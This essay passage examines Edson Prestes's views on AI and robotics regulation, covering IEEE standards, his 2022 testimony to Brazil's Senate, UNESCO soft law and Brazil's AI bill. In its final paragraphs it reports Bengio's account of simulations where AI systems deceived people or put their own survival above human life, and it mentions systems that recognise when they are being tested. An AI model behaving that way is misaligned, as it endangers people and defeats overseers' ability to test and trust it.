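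Even if IEEE 7007 were widely used, it would not force anyone to answer for a robot. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) divides standards into five types. Engineers can typically measure a product against three of them: specifications, test methods and set procedures. The other two offer guidelines or definitions. IEEE 7007 is mostly definitions, so a manufacturer could use all of its terms correctly and still sell a robot that reveals diagnoses. The standard has a term for a liability sanction, but someone with legal power has to impose one.

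That person also needs evidence, which an accident investigation can provide. Winfield and Studley cite a draft open standard for an "ethical black box" in social robots, a device comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder. IEEE 7007 could give investigators common labels for the data the device records. Someone independent must also have the authority to read the data and publish what went wrong.

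In the United States, the agency that investigates air accidents also investigates serious accidents involving self-driving cars. Britain's workplace safety regulator investigates industrial accidents, and Winfield and Studley say its remit arguably covers robots in hospitals and care homes. They found no agency responsible for working out how the same robot failed in a private home or how to prevent a similar accident. Product safety law still applies there, but if a family's care robot injured someone, the family might have to rely on the manufacturer to explain what went wrong.

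## Are voluntary ethics principles enough?

Prestes thinks voluntary principles are not enough. Speaking for himself, he has called for binding rules since at least 2018, although the texts he helped write at UNESCO and the IEEE are voluntary.

The earliest clear statement of Prestes's view is his reply to a survey that Pew Research Center published in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018). Pew asked 979 experts whether AI would leave most people better off by 2030, and 63% said it would. Pew did not choose the experts at random, so the figure describes only them. In his reply, printed in a chapter on solutions, Prestes writes that every field has a good side and a bad side. To avoid the bad side, he wants people to empathise with others and plan for harmful events "even if they have small probability to happen". He also wants laws "at national and international levels"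 against harm to people, other living beings and the environment.

He uses "empathy" to mean that developers should ask whether a technology will be useful to other people and whether it will hurt them. If they do, he expects AI and robotics to improve daily life. In his reply, he does not specify what the laws should contain or who would enforce them. Another respondent, Mechthild Schmidt Feist of New York University, also wanted global, enforceable legislation but thought it "highly unlikely".

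Two years later, Pew asked whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021) reports that 68% of the 602 respondents said no. Many thought companies would put profit first and governments would put control first. This sample wasn't random either, but the answers help explain why people who work on AI ethics often want laws as well.

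### What he told the Brazilian Senate

Prestes gave a much more detailed answer on 28 April 2022, when he spoke to a commission of jurists drafting an AI law for Brazil's Senate. The verbatim record, the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), is the best source for his views on regulation.

Prestes told the jurists that regulation was "urgent" and that AI was in its Wild West, a zone practically free of human rights. He said people know what human rights are but don't know how to apply them to technology, so they don't apply the law correctly either. He was also concerned because an automated profile had once got him wrong, and he had struggled to clear it up despite having a doctorate. He asked the jurists to imagine the same thing happening to someone who had not finished school.

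Prestes wanted the law to sort AI systems by risk. A chatbot that recommends the best Chinese restaurant in town would need little regulation. Other systems "have to be banned", including those that manipulate people, autonomous weapons that kill, and medical systems that decide whether a patient deserves to live. For example, he argued that a human specialist should decide who gets a bed in intensive care, because the specialist can see the whole case, while an AI system depends on limited data that a hacker could corrupt.

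For systems that the law allows, Prestes asked for impact assessments, continuing supervision and a way to compensate people when something fails. He also recommended regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision before selling them. He thought early testing mattered because a technology is almost impossible to withdraw once it is part of people's daily lives.

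Some of Prestes's examples are weaker than his conclusions. He cited the "Blue Whale" suicide game as a system that drove children to kill themselves, but that story was about people sending instructions to teenagers over social media. He also rejected robotic surgery based on deep learning because nobody could know that the operation would be "100% correct", a standard no human surgeon could meet. Dora Kaufman, on the same panel, made the better comparison when she said that the alternative to a biased system is usually a biased person. Prestes replied that you can at least ask a person why they refused someone credit. That is a good reason to demand explanations from AI systems, though people don't always explain their own decisions accurately.

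Prestes expected the objection that regulation would freeze innovation, and answered that a person's life matters much more than innovation for its own sake. This argument is persuasive for a system that could kill someone, but his proposal to sort systems by risk is more useful for deciding whether a start-up with a harmless product should have to fill in forms.

### How a voluntary text gains force

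UNESCO's member states chose to write a recommendation on AI ethics rather than a convention, which would have bound every state that ratified it. Each government must put the recommendation before its competent authorities, usually parliament, but need not follow it. Prestes told the Senate that the text should serve as a "compass" for national strategies. He and five co-authors later called it "soft law" in *AI and Brazil's Indigenous Populations* (Prestes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024).

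Soft law can still help people challenge a government. The article describes how Brazil made small-scale fishers re-register through a facial recognition system. The system failed to recognise fishers from several ethnic groups, especially Indigenous people and quilombolas, members of communities founded by people who had escaped slavery. In November 2022, the Federal Public Defender's Office recommended that the government drop the facial recognition requirement and follow the UNESCO text. The government did not have to comply, but the defenders could point out that Brazil had already agreed to the principles.

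A technical standard can also become hard to ignore without being law. Winfield and Studley give the example of electrical wiring in Britain, where following the relevant standard is the most widely accepted way to show that an installation is legal. An electrician who ignores it takes a considerable risk.

An example from Prestes's Senate testimony can show how this would work for AI. He described women who received much lower credit limits than their husbands despite having the same income. Suppose a state-owned bank wants to buy software that sets credit limits. The UNESCO Recommendation includes fairness and non-discrimination among its principles, but a supplier can agree with them without changing anything.

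The bank could start by requiring, in its call for bids, that suppliers have tested whether men and women with the same income and repayment history get the same credit limit. It needs a standard that describes the test, including how many applications to use and how large a gap counts as a failure, because a promise of "fairness" would be too vague to compare two bids.

The winning supplier then signs a contract that includes the same requirement, so the bank can withhold payment or sue if the software fails. The contract should also let an independent auditor run the test on real applications, because software that passes in the laboratory may behave differently with the bank's customers.

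If several banks want the same assurance, a certification body can test the software once and issue a certificate. This saves money, but the certificate is only as reliable as the test. It also needs an expiry date, since the supplier may update the software a month later.

These measures protect only the customers of banks that care enough to ask. A lender that profits from the unequal limits can buy different software. A law could require every lender to pass the test and let a regulator fine those that do not. By then, legislators could refer to a tested standard, which is much easier than inventing one.

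Prestes called technical standards a "seal of guarantee" and described a scale of transparency from level zero to level five, with different information for auditors, users and the people who debug a system. The scale is part of IEEE 7001, which is separate from the ethical ontology standard whose working group he chaired. A certificate would state which level a system had reached, and a system with too low a level could not be used in critical situations. This is probably his most useful idea on the subject, because engineers would define the levels in a voluntary standard and binding law would set the level required in a hospital or a court.

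### Brazil's readiness assessment and AI bill

In 2023, UNESCO invited a group led by Prestes to apply its Readiness Assessment Methodology in Brazil, a tool for assessing how prepared a country is to carry out the Recommendation. It combines a long questionnaire with consultations and covers a country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. It is meant to find gaps rather than rank countries.

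Prestes's group held public hearings and made recommendations. According to Prestes and colleagues, it made a particular effort to include Indigenous and quilombola representatives, who had barely taken part in the national debate. Brazil's 2021 AI strategy does not mention Indigenous peoples. The article names only one Indigenous person, Time'i Assurini, who had spoken at a congressional hearing on AI, in October 2023. By then Congress had been debating AI regulation for two years, and civil society groups had to press for his invitation. These criticisms are the six co-authors' own argument, not findings of the assessment.

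In the article, Prestes also comments on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, focusing more on who took part in the debate than on the bill's clauses. He and his co-authors write that the making of the law exemplifies "the silencing" of traditional communities and warn that "imported regulations" could create new forms of dependence.

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill, which grew out of the commission that had heard Prestes. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* describes it as reflecting the jurists' conclusions. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. Under that version, the duties on a system depend on its risk, which depends on how people use it. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which could count as low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when the authorities use it for mass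 surveillance in public places.

The Senate's text bans some uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and some kinds of harmful manipulation. It creates a national system of AI regulators under the data protection authority and allows fines of up to 50 million reais (about 9 million US dollars) per violation. According to an opinion by the IAB, Brazil's institute of lawyers, the text also has chapters on the rights of people affected by AI, civil liability, workers and copyright.

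Prestes had asked for risk levels, bans and supervision in 2022, so the bill matches much of what he wanted, but that does not mean he caused it. On the morning of the same hearing, Fabro Steibel, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, had recommended a scale from prohibited to encouraged uses, citing the European Union's draft law.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not passed it by August 2025. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, warned in a guide for companies that month that the text could still change. More than three years had passed since Prestes called regulation urgent. A company that discriminated in the meantime could still face action under Brazil's data protection and consumer laws, but not the bill's bans or fines.

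### The case for flexible rules

Caroline Tauk, who works in Brazil's judiciary, spoke shortly before Prestes and reached a different conclusion. She told the jurists that a proper system of risk levels would take much longer than the few months they had and would need people from outside the legal profession. In the time available, she preferred a law of general principles with "regulated self-regulation", in which companies write the detailed rules under public oversight. She thought Brazil might otherwise freeze its AI industry with rules that turned out to be wrong.

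This is a serious argument, and the commission did have an awkward design, with 18 jurists and no engineers. But Tauk also gave a good reason to doubt her own solution. She said later in the session that if the law was unclear, 18,000 Brazilian judges would end up deciding what it meant. General principles are among the least clear laws a parliament can pass. Kaufman said more bluntly that the usual AI principles have no practical application. She pointed out that the most damaging systems had mostly gone wrong because of the data and variables their developers chose, and auditors can check both.

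Senator Marcos Pontes, vice-chair of the Senate's AI committee, told Congresso em Foco that waiting would not put the public at risk because large companies already have compliance departments. The fishers' case is a good counterexample because a government registry used the facial recognition that shut them out, and no company's compliance department was responsible for their access to the registry.

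Self-regulation also depends on companies continuing to want it. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, recall that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other technology leaders asked the US Congress in 2023 for extensive, preventive regulation, including an agency to license AI models. Two years later, the industry was telling Congress something very different, which they attribute partly to its alignment with the Trump administration. Mendes had a stake in the Brazilian bill, as rapporteur of the commission that heard Prestes, but the industry's reversal is a matter of public record. Brasil de Fato reported that Google and Meta were among the companies resisting the bill before the Senate vote.

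A stronger case for flexibility is that AI changes faster than parliaments legislate. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga (2026), in *Agile AI governance*, argue that governance should adapt continuously and monitor systems in real time instead of reviewing them every few years. Prestes agrees at least in part. He and Charmaine Ng wrote *It's time we embrace an agile approach to regulating AI*, an article the World Economic Forum published in November 2023. Its summary describes the growing differences between countries' rules as a serious threat to progress on AI's risks and opportunities. CSEA, a Nigerian research centre, cites the article for the idea that agile regulation could focus on cooperation between jurisdictions.

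But agile rules do not have to be voluntary. Parliament could make non-discrimination in lending a permanent legal duty and let a regulator update the test for it each year. A sandbox also works best when backed by law, because somebody needs the power to stop a trial that is hurting people. Voluntary standards can also be slow. IEEE 7007 took four years, longer than the Senate took to get from the jurists' hearings to its vote.

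Voluntary rules are therefore best used to find out what works while parliament is still debating, especially for low-risk products. They are a poor substitute for law where a company or government agency gains from the harm, because that is when it has most reason to ignore them.

### When the developer is abroad

Prestes pointed to a limit of national law at the VinFuture symposium in December 2025, warning that an AI system developed in one country can reach the rest of the world within hours through digital platforms, according to VietNamNet. He made a related point to the Brazilian Senate in 2022, saying that all of Brazil's technology came from abroad and that countries needed ways to work together when something failed.

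A regulator in Brasília can fine a foreign company that has an office or customers in Brazil, but it can do much less about a model that anyone can download and run from a developer with no business there. This is the practical reason Prestes demands international as well as national laws in his Pew reply.

In Hanoi he added that a nation that only uses technology "will always depend on others", while one that develops it can protect its own values. This is partly true, since a country with its own engineers can train a model on its own languages and properly inspect foreign products before buying them. But developing technology at home doesn't guarantee that it will respect people's rights. The fishers' registry excluded Brazilians even though their own government ran it.

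His calls for common rules are also in some tension with the warning he signed in 2024 about imported rules. The two are compatible if countries like Brazil help write the common rules, but they conflict when a small group of rich countries writes them first and everyone else must copy them or be left out.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned the same symposium about a different danger. Việt Nam News reports his estimate that autonomous AI agents could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in "as little as five to 10 years". He pointed to simulations in which AI systems deceived people or put their own survival ahead of human life. Bengio also wants international regulation, but he asks for research into technical safeguards as well, which developers would need before they could comply with a law requiring safe agents.

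Prestes had set this problem aside in 2022. He told the Senate that AI exceeding human abilities might be 200 years away and that "this is a discussion that does not belong to us at this moment". That estimate looks much less plausible now, and it was a risky basis for a law even then. It is also hard to reconcile with his own advice to Pew to prepare for harmful events even when they seem unlikely. His proposals can still help, since a regulator could use sandboxes and bans for autonomous agents as well as for credit software. But the regulator would first need tests that can detect deception by a system that may recognise when it is being tested.
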